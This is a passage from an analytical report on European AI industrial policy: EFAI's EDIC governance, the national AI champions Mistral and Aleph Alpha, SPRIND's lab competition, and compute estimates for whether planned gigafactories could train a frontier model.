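The founders want to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects involving several countries. At least three member states must apply together. The Commission can then establish the consortium by its own decision, without the Council regulation that CFG's joint undertaking would need.

An EDIC has an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints the director. Companies may join, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much money the other members pay. A state can become a member by contributing something other than money, such as computing time. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about work that centrally managed EU programmes help fund.

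Under these rules, Schwarz Digits, AMD and the other partners could provide about 80% of EFAI's funding and still be unable to outvote the governments. This would partly address Hoos and Irgens' worry about companies. But the founders could also use the EDIC only for the public contributions and run the laboratory through a separate non-profit, whose board might give companies more power. A company that pays €100 million can also have influence without a majority, because it can decline to pay again.

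The Alliance for Language Technologies, which CFG cited as an example of a weak network, is also an EDIC, but its small budget probably hurt it more than its legal form did. EFAI has fewer members and much more money. However, other EU countries have the right to join an EDIC later on fair terms, so the founders can't keep EFAI small by refusing newcomers. They would have to protect the research budget in the statutes, for example by ruling out national quotas for staff and projects.

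Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, as a member of EFAI's advisory committee. IDEAS is also the only Polish partner in ELAI. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few senior people, and they could help keep the two bodies from duplicating work.

No director or site had been widely reported by 5 December. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as EFAI's expected start of operations, four to seven months after the launch. A small founding team could probably begin by then, but a full laboratory would take longer because good candidates will want to know who is in charge and where they would live before leaving their current jobs.

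An EDIC's statutes must also specify who owns its intellectual property. The founders want open science and new start-ups, but these aims conflict to some extent because investors prefer companies whose technology isn't freely available to rivals. EFAI could publish its research and let departing staff profit from their experience. It could also give its start-ups or private partners access to research a few months before publication, but then its science would no longer be fully open.

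Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) reported that Schwarz Digits is also competing for a gigafactory. If it wins one, it will need customers, which might include EFAI or its start-ups. That could suit both sides, but somebody other than Schwarz Digits should decide whether EFAI buys from it.

### What it is supposed to research

The Élysée published EFAI's research plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". The laboratory is to take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital alone and need more computing and engineering than universities can provide. Le Fil IA gives models of the physical world as an example.

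A world model learns to predict what will happen next in a scene, rather than the next piece of text. For example, given a video of a table and a robot's planned movement, it predicts what the table will look like afterwards. The robot can then test many movements in the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Europe has many factories and vehicles that could use such models.

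The gap between investors and universities is narrower than the founders suggest. The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion for a Paris company that builds world models, which Google DeepMind also develops. Reinforcement learning and agents, both on the list from February, are already central to the leading developers' work.

EFAI can still do things that these companies have little reason to do. It could publish its failures so that other laboratories don't repeat them, and keep working on a subject that won't lead to a product for ten years. But its funding lasts only five years, so a ten-year project would need more money before anyone knew whether it had worked.

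With €200 million a year, EFAI is sensible to stay out of the race to build bigger language models. It will still have to pay to train some fairly large models to find out which of its ideas are good, because many ideas look better than existing methods in small experiments and then lose their advantage in large ones.

If one of them is, turning it into a competitive product will probably cost far more than EFAI has. Its start-ups would have to raise that money from private investors, many of them American, or sell themselves to a larger company, as Finland's Silo AI did. The founders could make this less likely by agreeing on follow-up funding in advance, perhaps through the Commission's planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund.

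### How much EFAI resembles CERN

| Feature | CERN | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty between governments | An EDIC, established by a Commission decision |
| Funding | Contributions from member states, with no end date | Commitments for five years, mostly from companies |
| Equipment | Its own accelerators | Time on supercomputers that also serve other users |
| Results | Published | Open science, but also start-ups |
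| Control | Member states | Member states in the EDIC; the laboratory's own board may differ |

EFAI is most like CERN in its commitment to open research and least like it in funding. Its funding of a little over €200 million a year is about a seventh of CERN's budget, and at most about a third even if its computing time is counted at market prices. It is about 2% of what CFG wanted to spend each year. But it is more than three times what the EU spent each year on the Human Brain Project, and EFAI doesn't have to share it among 155 institutions, as that project did.

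The lack of a treaty could matter soon. Macron's term ends in May 2027, the same quarter in which EFAI should start work, and he can't stand again. A new French president could not quickly cancel a treaty, but without one could easily decide to give the GPU-hours to French scientists instead. Withdrawing will be harder once the Commission has established the EDIC and France has committed to fixed contributions, so the founders have a good reason to finish the legal work before the spring.

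EFAI doesn't own a machine, but this is less of a handicap than it would be for CERN, because a laboratory that borrows chips can move to newer ones as EuroHPC and its members buy them. However, EFAI has less control over its schedule than CERN, where physicists decide together when to run the accelerator. EFAI's researchers may have to wait for other users' jobs to finish. The states could largely solve this by reserving a fixed block of several thousand chips for EFAI on one machine.

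CERN also has members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which together host at least five of the eight top centres in ELAI. Neither country is a founder of EFAI, but an EDIC can admit non-EU countries, and adding these two would probably improve EFAI's research more than adding several smaller EU members.

### Expectations for the new laboratory

According to Hürriyet Daily News, Macron closed the Paris summit by saying that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that he was convinced "we can win this race". He was speaking about European AI in general, including the eight companies' projects, but news outlets soon described EFAI in similar terms. Benchmark.pl wrote in its headline that Europe was challenging the United States and China, and Telecompaper reported that the laboratory would work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese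 providers.

The founders gave EFAI a different job. New architectures may reduce Europe's dependence in ten years, but a company that needs a good model in 2028 will have to get one elsewhere. Quaero had the same problem when Chirac presented its search research as a rival to Google. If ministers judge EFAI by whether it has caught up with OpenAI, it will look like a failure even if its research is excellent, and they will have less reason to renew its funding after five years.

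The Centre for Future Generations had said in advance that the initiative would need, among other things, a clear mission, a workable way to share resources, adequate security, agile governance, and leaders who understand both technology and politics. EFAI has made the most progress on resources. Its mission is reasonably clear on paper, provided that politicians stick to it. Its choice of director will matter more than either, because the director will have to turn a broad list of subjects into a few large projects and say no to seven governments that each have favourites.

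Some of EFAI's supporters also want Europe to spend much more on AI. Two weeks before the launch, 54 entrepreneurs and scientists, including LeCun, called for a radical increase in AI investment in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, as Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026) reported. Sankowski also signed the appeal, according to Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI* (2026). EFAI does not meet their demand for public money, since most of its funding comes from companies. Governments could use EFAI as an excuse to leave AI research out of the new budget, but if its partners lose interest, the laboratory will need public money soon after its private funding ends in about 2032.

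## National AI companies and the states behind them

France and Germany helped found EFAI, but each had already supported a domestic AI company. French politicians backed Mistral, which three researchers started in Paris in 2023 and which is now Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. Germany backed Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that has since given up building such models and is merging with the Canadian developer Cohere.

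### How a state can support a company

A state can buy shares, usually through a public investment bank such as France's Bpifrance. It then shares in any profit and can attach conditions to its money. Canada is putting C$1.6 billion into Cohere, which promised in return to stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). At the reported valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*), that buys only about 4% of the company, so even a small shareholder can evidently get a valuable promise if it negotiates before it pays.

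Purchase contracts give the company revenue without diluting its owners' stakes, and they give the state software it can use. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a release from Germany's digital ministry, the companies would automate invoice checks and build assistants for civil servants and citizens. The release gave no sum, and the financing was to be settled in a binding agreement due by mid-2026. The partnership also pairs a French supplier with a German one, which closely resembles geographic return.

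Cheap computing matters most to young companies. Mistral developed its first model using EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer and chips from a commercial cloud. This support costs the state little when the machine already exists, but it brings few benefits in return once the company can afford its own chips.

Diplomatic support costs governments even less. Ministers can introduce a company to foreign buyers and partners, and in return they gain some influence over where it expands. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Ten weeks later Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger, which had political backing from both countries, according to The Decoder. In 2025 President Macron had urged French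 television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, though few seem to have switched.

A government can also press for rules that suit its champion. This requires no public spending, but it may leave competitors and the public worse off.

### Mistral's money and shareholders

Mistral's founders are Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's AI laboratory in Paris. They raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product.

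| Funding round | Raised | Approximate valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

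The five rounds total almost €5.8 billion, enough to pay for about two months of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

ASML supplied €1.3 billion of Mistral's 2025 round and received about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. The co-leads in 2026 included the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of roughly €5 billion that the Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies need not raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Bpifrance and Luxembourg among the investors, along with NVIDIA, Salesforce's investment arm, funds managed by BlackRock and several American venture capital firms.

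Public investors therefore own part of Mistral but are far from controlling it. All the investors in the 2026 round together bought less than 15%. France's foreign investment law gives stronger protection, because it lets the government block a non-European takeover of a company in a sensitive technology even if the state owns none of it.

In February 2026 Mensch said that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Despite that growth, a company spending billions on chips will need investors or lenders for some time. In March Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Even at EuroHPC's rate for the B200, these would count as about 44,000 H100-equivalents, more than a large gigafactory needs when it opens. Mistral is planning another site in Sweden.

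Mistral's customers include Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Luxembourg's government is both a partner of Mistral and a shareholder. This gives the government some reason to favour Mistral over a better supplier, since its orders help raise the value of its shares.

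### From a small open model to Large 4

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, five months after its founding. It had about seven billion parameters, and anyone could download and use it for free. The company kept the weights of some later models to itself, including the first Mistral Large in February 2024, because selling access brought in money that free downloads did not. In December 2025 it returned to open weights for its largest model with Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters.

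Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch over roughly two months in its own European data centres. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of chips at 3,800. The training data cover more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

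The second of the two compute formulas gives a rough estimate of the training run's size. A Grace Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, 3,800 of them would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could have raised the total to about Meta's level. The run was still much bigger than any that public computing has so far supported in Europe, and it used nearly twice as much computing as EUROPA's whole allocation could provide at the same efficiency.

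Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company used the three weeks in between for more training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Stored at one byte per parameter, Large 4 fits on a single server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, so a ministry or a bank can run it without sending data to anyone else.

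Mistral ranks its new model, Large 4, first among Western open models and is marketing it to companies that fear being cut off from closed ones (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the preview version 38 points on its general index. That was the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China, but open models from four Chinese developers, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored higher (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

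On 27 October Artificial Analysis changed the index so that 60% of its tests use private questions or secret answers. Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 points, a long way behind the frontier, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Eleven other models with open or soon-to-be-open weights also lost 12 to 16 points. The new scores are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, because developers can tune models to public tests, either deliberately or by letting the questions into the training data.

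A shortage of chips explains part of this, but Chinese developers did better despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Large 4 is cheap, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. The gap between Large 4 and the best models may not matter much to a customer that needs a private system to sort documents or answer routine questions, but it matters more for difficult programming or research.

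### Lobbying on the AI Act

Mistral was seven months old when it became an issue in the final negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. He and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, campaigned against strict rules, and Aleph Alpha lobbied in Berlin for a similar result.

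Mensch argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, because the same model can write poems or help treat patients. Strict duties on every model would also burden a start-up more than Google. But a hospital or a small software firm can't see how a developer trained its model or fix a fault inside it, so rules that apply only to users would leave them responsible for the developer's mistakes.

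The negotiators kept binding duties but exempted open models from some of them, and reserved the heaviest for models with the most training compute. In February 2024, after they had agreed on the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several members of the European Parliament complained that governments had weakened the law for a European champion that was now working with Microsoft.

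The partnership showed how little the French government knew, or told others, about the plans of the company it was defending. It didn't make Mistral an American company, because the sum was small and the partnership was not exclusive. Mistral signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, the same month Mensch and other executives asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. By the estimate above, Large 4 is over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the Act's heaviest duties now apply to Mistral too.

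### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, founded Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach in 2019, four years before Mistral was founded. Aleph Alpha released its first large models before ChatGPT came out and sold them mainly to public bodies and companies that wanted to keep their data in Germany.

In November 2023, Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million from investors led by Bosch's venture capital arm, the Schwarz Group and an AI innovation park in Heilbronn. Later German press reports put the equity at only about €110 million. Most of the rest was research funding from the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, the supermarket group's owner, along with orders from the investors. Research funding pays salaries, and orders bring in money only when the company delivers, but neither shows that an investor expects to profit from owning the company. Mistral raised €385 million in December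 2023.

Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a news item from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. In 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer enough for a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI, including other developers' models. It has since abandoned large general models like those behind ChatGPT, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters.

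Andrulis left in January 2026, and the Schwarz Group bought the shares held by Bosch's venture arm, according to the blog Xpert.Digital. In April Cohere announced its merger with Aleph Alpha. Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported. The companies signed the agreement on 16 September and expected to close the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved. The combined company would keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and research would continue in Heidelberg, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026).

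The Schwarz Group has promised Cohere €500 million. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this "structured financing", a term that can cover loans and convertible debt as well as shares, so the figure calls for the same caution as the one in 2023. The combined company is to offer its models on Schwarz's own cloud, STACKIT. With its EFAI contribution and its interest in a gigafactory, Schwarz, a supermarket owner, now supports German AI in most of the ways a state might.

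Germany wanted an AI developer of its own, but it will have a share in one whose largest owners are in North America. Aleph Alpha's staff may well do better inside a well-funded company. Aleph Alpha had far less early equity and far fewer paying customers than Mistral, and political enthusiasm could not make up for the lack of either.

### Germany's competition for new laboratories

SPRIND, the German innovation agency, chose to look for new companies instead of backing another favourite. Its *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025) announced the Next Frontier AI Challenge, a €125 million competition meant to produce three European laboratories that train their own models and sell products.

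| Stage | Teams, at most | Funding per team, at most | Length | What teams must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | 7 months | First evidence that the idea works |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | 8 months | Reliable engineering, and results that improve with scale |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | 9 months | A working prototype and early products |

The maximum payments add up to €124.5 million, and a winner would receive €26.5 million over two years. SPRIND takes no shares in return. An international jury decides who advances, and its members include Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence and Philipp Herzig of SAP. The first eliminations are due in February 2027, and the competition ends in autumn 2028.

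Each team had to propose an approach that could improve at least tenfold on something important, such as the amount of data or energy a model needs. The rules exclude copies of existing models and plans that rely mainly on making them bigger, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND reasons that Europe can't afford to compete using current methods, so it should try to be early with whatever replaces them.

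In July 2026 SPRIND chose ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries: three from Germany, two each from the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) names eight of them: Aionic Labs, UMA, Weight Space Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs, Feyer and Ontic Labs. Some teams are building world models for robots, and others want to build systems that keep learning while in use. One is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images.

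German taxpayers are therefore funding seven teams from other countries, four of them outside the EU. The programme ignores nationality more completely than most joint European programmes have, perhaps because only one government had to agree to it.

The competition has two weaknesses. First, each team gets €3 million in the first stage, which would rent a few hundred H100s for seven months if the team spent nothing on salaries. The jury will therefore have to eliminate at least four of the ten teams based on small experiments, which don't reliably predict how large models will perform. Second, SPRIND wants to help each winner raise €1 billion after the competition, nearly 40 times its prize money, but doesn't have that much in its own budget.

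Private investors have already paid this much for new ideas. LeCun's AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised more than $1 billion in their first rounds, as SPRIND (2026) pointed out. Both had famous founders, so the competition is most useful for good researchers whom investors don't yet know. Because SPRIND holds no shares, it can do little to stop a successful team from selling itself to an American company.

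SPRIND has also started working with other governments. In September 2026, it and NADI, a new Dutch agency, opened a €40 million competition to cut the time it takes to design AI chips from years to weeks, according to *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### National computing and public models

France's largest AI investment figure is the €109 billion of pledges that Macron announced at the Paris summit in February 2025, mostly from foreign funds and companies that want to build data centres. Under one of the resulting plans, Bpifrance, Mistral, NVIDIA and the Emirati fund MGX would build a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. It would have more power than the seven gigafactories must provide for computing. However, investors can delay or shrink their pledges, and the operator decides who rents the chips.

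The British government owns more of what it pays for. It funded Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 GH200 chips, the same type JUPITER uses, and plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. It has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports domestic companies.

Switzerland has built a model without a national AI company. Researchers at its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with weights, code and a full account of the data. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, or about a third of the estimate for Large 4. In Germany, a research consortium followed with Soofi S, an open model for German-language applications that companies can run on their own hardware (Ermisch (2026), in *AI made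 in Germany*). Such models are valuable for research and for languages that American companies neglect, but their makers have no sales to fund the next version, so each one needs another grant.

### National champions or one joint effort

Companies have been much faster than joint institutions. Mistral released a model within five months of its founding, while EFAI's planners will have taken about a year and a half to go from announcement to the start of work. A company also finds out quickly whether anyone wants its product. And several companies can try different strategies. Mistral kept building general models when Aleph Alpha gave up on them. If Europe had relied on a single company that made Aleph Alpha's choices, it would have had no company still building general models.

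However, a national champion can abandon the goal its government wanted it to pursue. No German minister could make Aleph Alpha keep training large models. Mistral still promises frontier research, but it also argues that customers now care more about controlling the model they use than about who has the most powerful one. If installing adequate models in banks proves more profitable than competing with Anthropic, Mistral's shareholders will probably be content with that. A public laboratory with a fixed mission would be harder to divert, at least by its customers.

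Each of these efforts is too small, which is the usual argument for merging them, but a merger would help less than it seems. Mistral's €3 billion round, the C$7 billion that Cohere is trying to raise, EFAI's starting money, Domyn's financing and SPRIND's competition total about €9.4 billion. Anthropic would spend that on computing and infrastructure in a little over three months. A merger would also cause delays and drive away some of the best staff, since people who left Google to start a company may not want to work for seven governments. A joint effort becomes much more attractive if governments bring tens of billions in new money, because a single developer could then spend it on one very large model.

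Neither approach would free Europe from American chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says most other advanced economies share this dependence on foreign supply chains (cited in Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*).

With the money now available, governments would do better to buy jointly from several European companies and leave EFAI to do the research that those companies won't fund. The Franco-German agreement with Mistral and SAP could become such a purchase if other suppliers can compete for it. Besides a promise to stay European, governments should require the right to keep running any model they buy, with its weights on their own servers. If a foreign company then took over the supplier, they would lose access to the next version but could keep using the one they have.

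## Whether Europe's planned computing could train a frontier model

Mistral used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Large 4. OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times as much, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). A gigafactory could narrow that gap if it had enough chips, someone in Europe wanted to use them for a much larger training run, and the operator let one developer use most of them for months.

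### How large a model each site could train

The formula for available compute gives an estimate for each site. Assume that an H100-equivalent performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, that a training run reaches 35% of this peak, and that it lasts 90 days. For a large gigafactory at its minimum full size, the result is:

**100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

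| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, the whole machine | 24,000 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 years |
| Medium gigafactory at opening | 25,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 years |
| Large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 years |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 15 months |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |

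Even the smallest of these sites could train a bigger model than Large 4. But none could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training within about nine months, the longest run that makes economic sense.

A very good engineering team might reach 60% of peak, which would cut the 11 months to about six and a half. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic would also help. But EuroHPC's way of counting chips overstates the newer ones. It counts a B200 as 3.2 H100s, whereas *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts it as about 2.5. Epoch AI, where Cottier and Bye work, compares chips by their 8-bit speed, as *Largest AI Data Center* explains. By that measure, a gigafactory that used B200s to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents on EuroHPC's count would have about 78,000, and its 90-day run would fall to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

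A site with 100,000 actual B200s could match GPT-6 Astra's training in about four and a half months. But the EU would not pay extra for the additional chips, so the operator would have to find other customers for them.

EFAI's planned 100 million GPU-hours a year would provide 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips like JUPITER's, so the five-year total would be less than OpenAI used for one model. If EFAI used three-quarters of its hours for experiments, it would have about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for large runs, somewhat less than Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. This is plenty for testing whether a new method keeps working as models grow.

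EUROPA has far less. Its prize of roughly 8.2 million GPU-hours amounts to about 10²⁵ FLOP, and whether that is enough depends on the design of the model. A dense model with the required 400 billion parameters uses all of them on every token, while a sparse one (a mixture of experts) might use 20 billion. Suppose the consortium trains on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used:

| 400-billion-parameter model | Parameters used per token | Training compute | GPU-hours at 35% of peak | Share of EUROPA's prize |
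|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 million | 350% |
| Sparse | 20 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 million | 18% |

EUROPA therefore has to build a sparse model, as planned. If the main training run reaches 26% of peak performance, as EUROPA's engineers did on JUPITER, it would use nearly a quarter of the prize compute and leave the rest for experiments and later training. This could produce a useful multilingual model, but the main run would use less than 1/500 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

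### The American and Chinese machines

The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, its power for computing at 946 megawatts and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. The whole site could train GPT-6 Astra in about a month. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027.

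Two other American sites are of similar size. The New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic share has a power capacity of 1,037 megawatts, slightly more than Colossus 2, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The seven gigafactories together are to have at least 930 megawatts of power and cost €30 billion, about the same as Colossus 2 on both measures. But Epoch AI's method would count their planned minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents as about 470,000 if the operators used B200s, which is 42% of what Colossus 2 already had in August 2026.

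The comparison with China is more encouraging. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in the country, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which chips Huawei had been selling when each building opened. A full-size large gigafactory would have about as much computing power.

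Chinese companies have trained open models that outscore Mistral's without a cluster as large as xAI's Colossus, although they can combine several sites or rent chips abroad. Matching the Chinese models is therefore a more realistic aim for a gigafactory than matching OpenAI's, but it would still require a developer as good as those companies.

The gigafactories will do little to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than 60 of the largest AI data centres have the combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of all AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, to which the seven gigafactories would add little more than 1%. Snabe, the EU's envoy, wants Europe's share to reach 15% by 2030.

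The American developers can also pay for the next machine out of sales. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of a yearly report by the investor Nathan Benaich. At the late-summer rate, they take in as much in four months as Europe plans to invest in all seven gigafactories. Parekh mentions a computing bill of $750 billion in Anthropic's draft stock-market filing, which is more than 20 times the European programme, though it must cover many years.

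### What the operators have to deliver

Open Future quotes von der Leyen as saying in September 2025 that gigafactories would help start-ups to "develop, train, and deploy their next-generation AI models". When the call opened, Stan described the gigafactories as a way to train frontier models without depending on the United States. The contracts allow such training but do not require it.

Public users will share the gigafactories' machines with commercial customers. The most important clause for a developer covers large training runs. EuroHPC JU wants operators to provide "a single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy jobs, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". The operator and the public buyers must also agree on the timing.

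How much this matters depends on the public's share of the site's computing time, which is about 14%. Even if the public paid half the normal price, it would get only 28%.

The public's 14% of the time at a full-size large site equals 14,000 H100-equivalents in constant use. In 90 days, these could perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about enough to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the operator instead gave a developer the entire site until the public's hours for the year ran out, the developer would have it for 51 days and could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as much. But the customers who pay for the other 86% of the time would have to stop work for seven weeks, and few operators could agree to that while promising them reliable service.

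These figures hold only if one team gets every public hour, but the first contract for a large site sets aside 40% of those hours for ready-made AI services. Without them, the public's share of a full-size large site falls to about 8,400 H100-equivalents, or 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Mistral used roughly as much computing for Large 4, on its own chips. The EU controls only about half of this reduced share, and the host government decides who uses the rest.

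EuroHPC JU requires a bidding consortium to have earned at least €5 million in three years from selling AI computing to a varied group of customers. Unlike applicants for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the consortium does not need to have trained a large model, and none of the scoring criteria for bids is for producing one.

The operator also has to recover its costs from other customers and bring in more European ones over time. This is a good way to spread access, but it may make the chips harder to get for a developer that needs most of the site.

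EuroHPC JU could fix much of this without a new tender. It can change the mix of services in later contracts, so it could spend most of the second phase's money on direct access to chips. It could also arrange in advance to use a fixed block of the operator's chips for a few months each year. The operator would want a higher price for this, but could plan its other contracts around it.

### Who would rent a gigafactory for training

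The tender partly addresses Open Future's objection that the EU is building ahead of European demand. Bidders have to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts, not just a forecast. But letters of intent are weak commitments, and the customers may be American.

Only a few European organisations might want to do a very large training run. Mistral trains in its own data centres, Domyn has the Colosseum supercomputer, and EFAI is to use public supercomputers. SPRIND's three winners will get at most €26.5 million each, which would not pay for many days on a whole gigafactory.

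Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days amounts to 216 million H100-hours. At the estimated cost of €0.75 an hour, that would cost about €160 million. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H100, it would cost $320–650 million. Mistral could pay either sum from the €3 billion it raised in September. However, the final run typically accounts for only a tenth to a quarter of a developer's spending on research computing. Even at €0.75 an hour, the total computing cost for a model of that size would therefore be about €650 million to €1.6 billion, well above Mistral's annualised revenue in February.

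Matching GPT-6 Astra's training would take about 800 million hours of chip time, which would cost $1.2–2.4 billion at market prices. The Centre for Future Generations has similarly warned, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

A developer could train a frontier model on rented chips. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 2 without owning the chips there. An American developer could rent part of a gigafactory under the exemption for anchor customers, but it already has much larger sites for training. It would more likely use the gigafactory's chips to run finished models for European customers.

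The Centre for Future Generations expected the gigafactories to supply the large-scale computing for the laboratory that became EFAI. The EU could still arrange this by reserving a share of their hours for EFAI. A 7% share would be about 61 million H100-equivalent hours a year at one full-size large site and about 184 million at all three. EFAI would then have nearly three times the computing its founders have planned. Start-ups and public administrations would lose those hours, and many would complain, but EFAI would put the time to better use for frontier research.

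### Opening in 2028 or later

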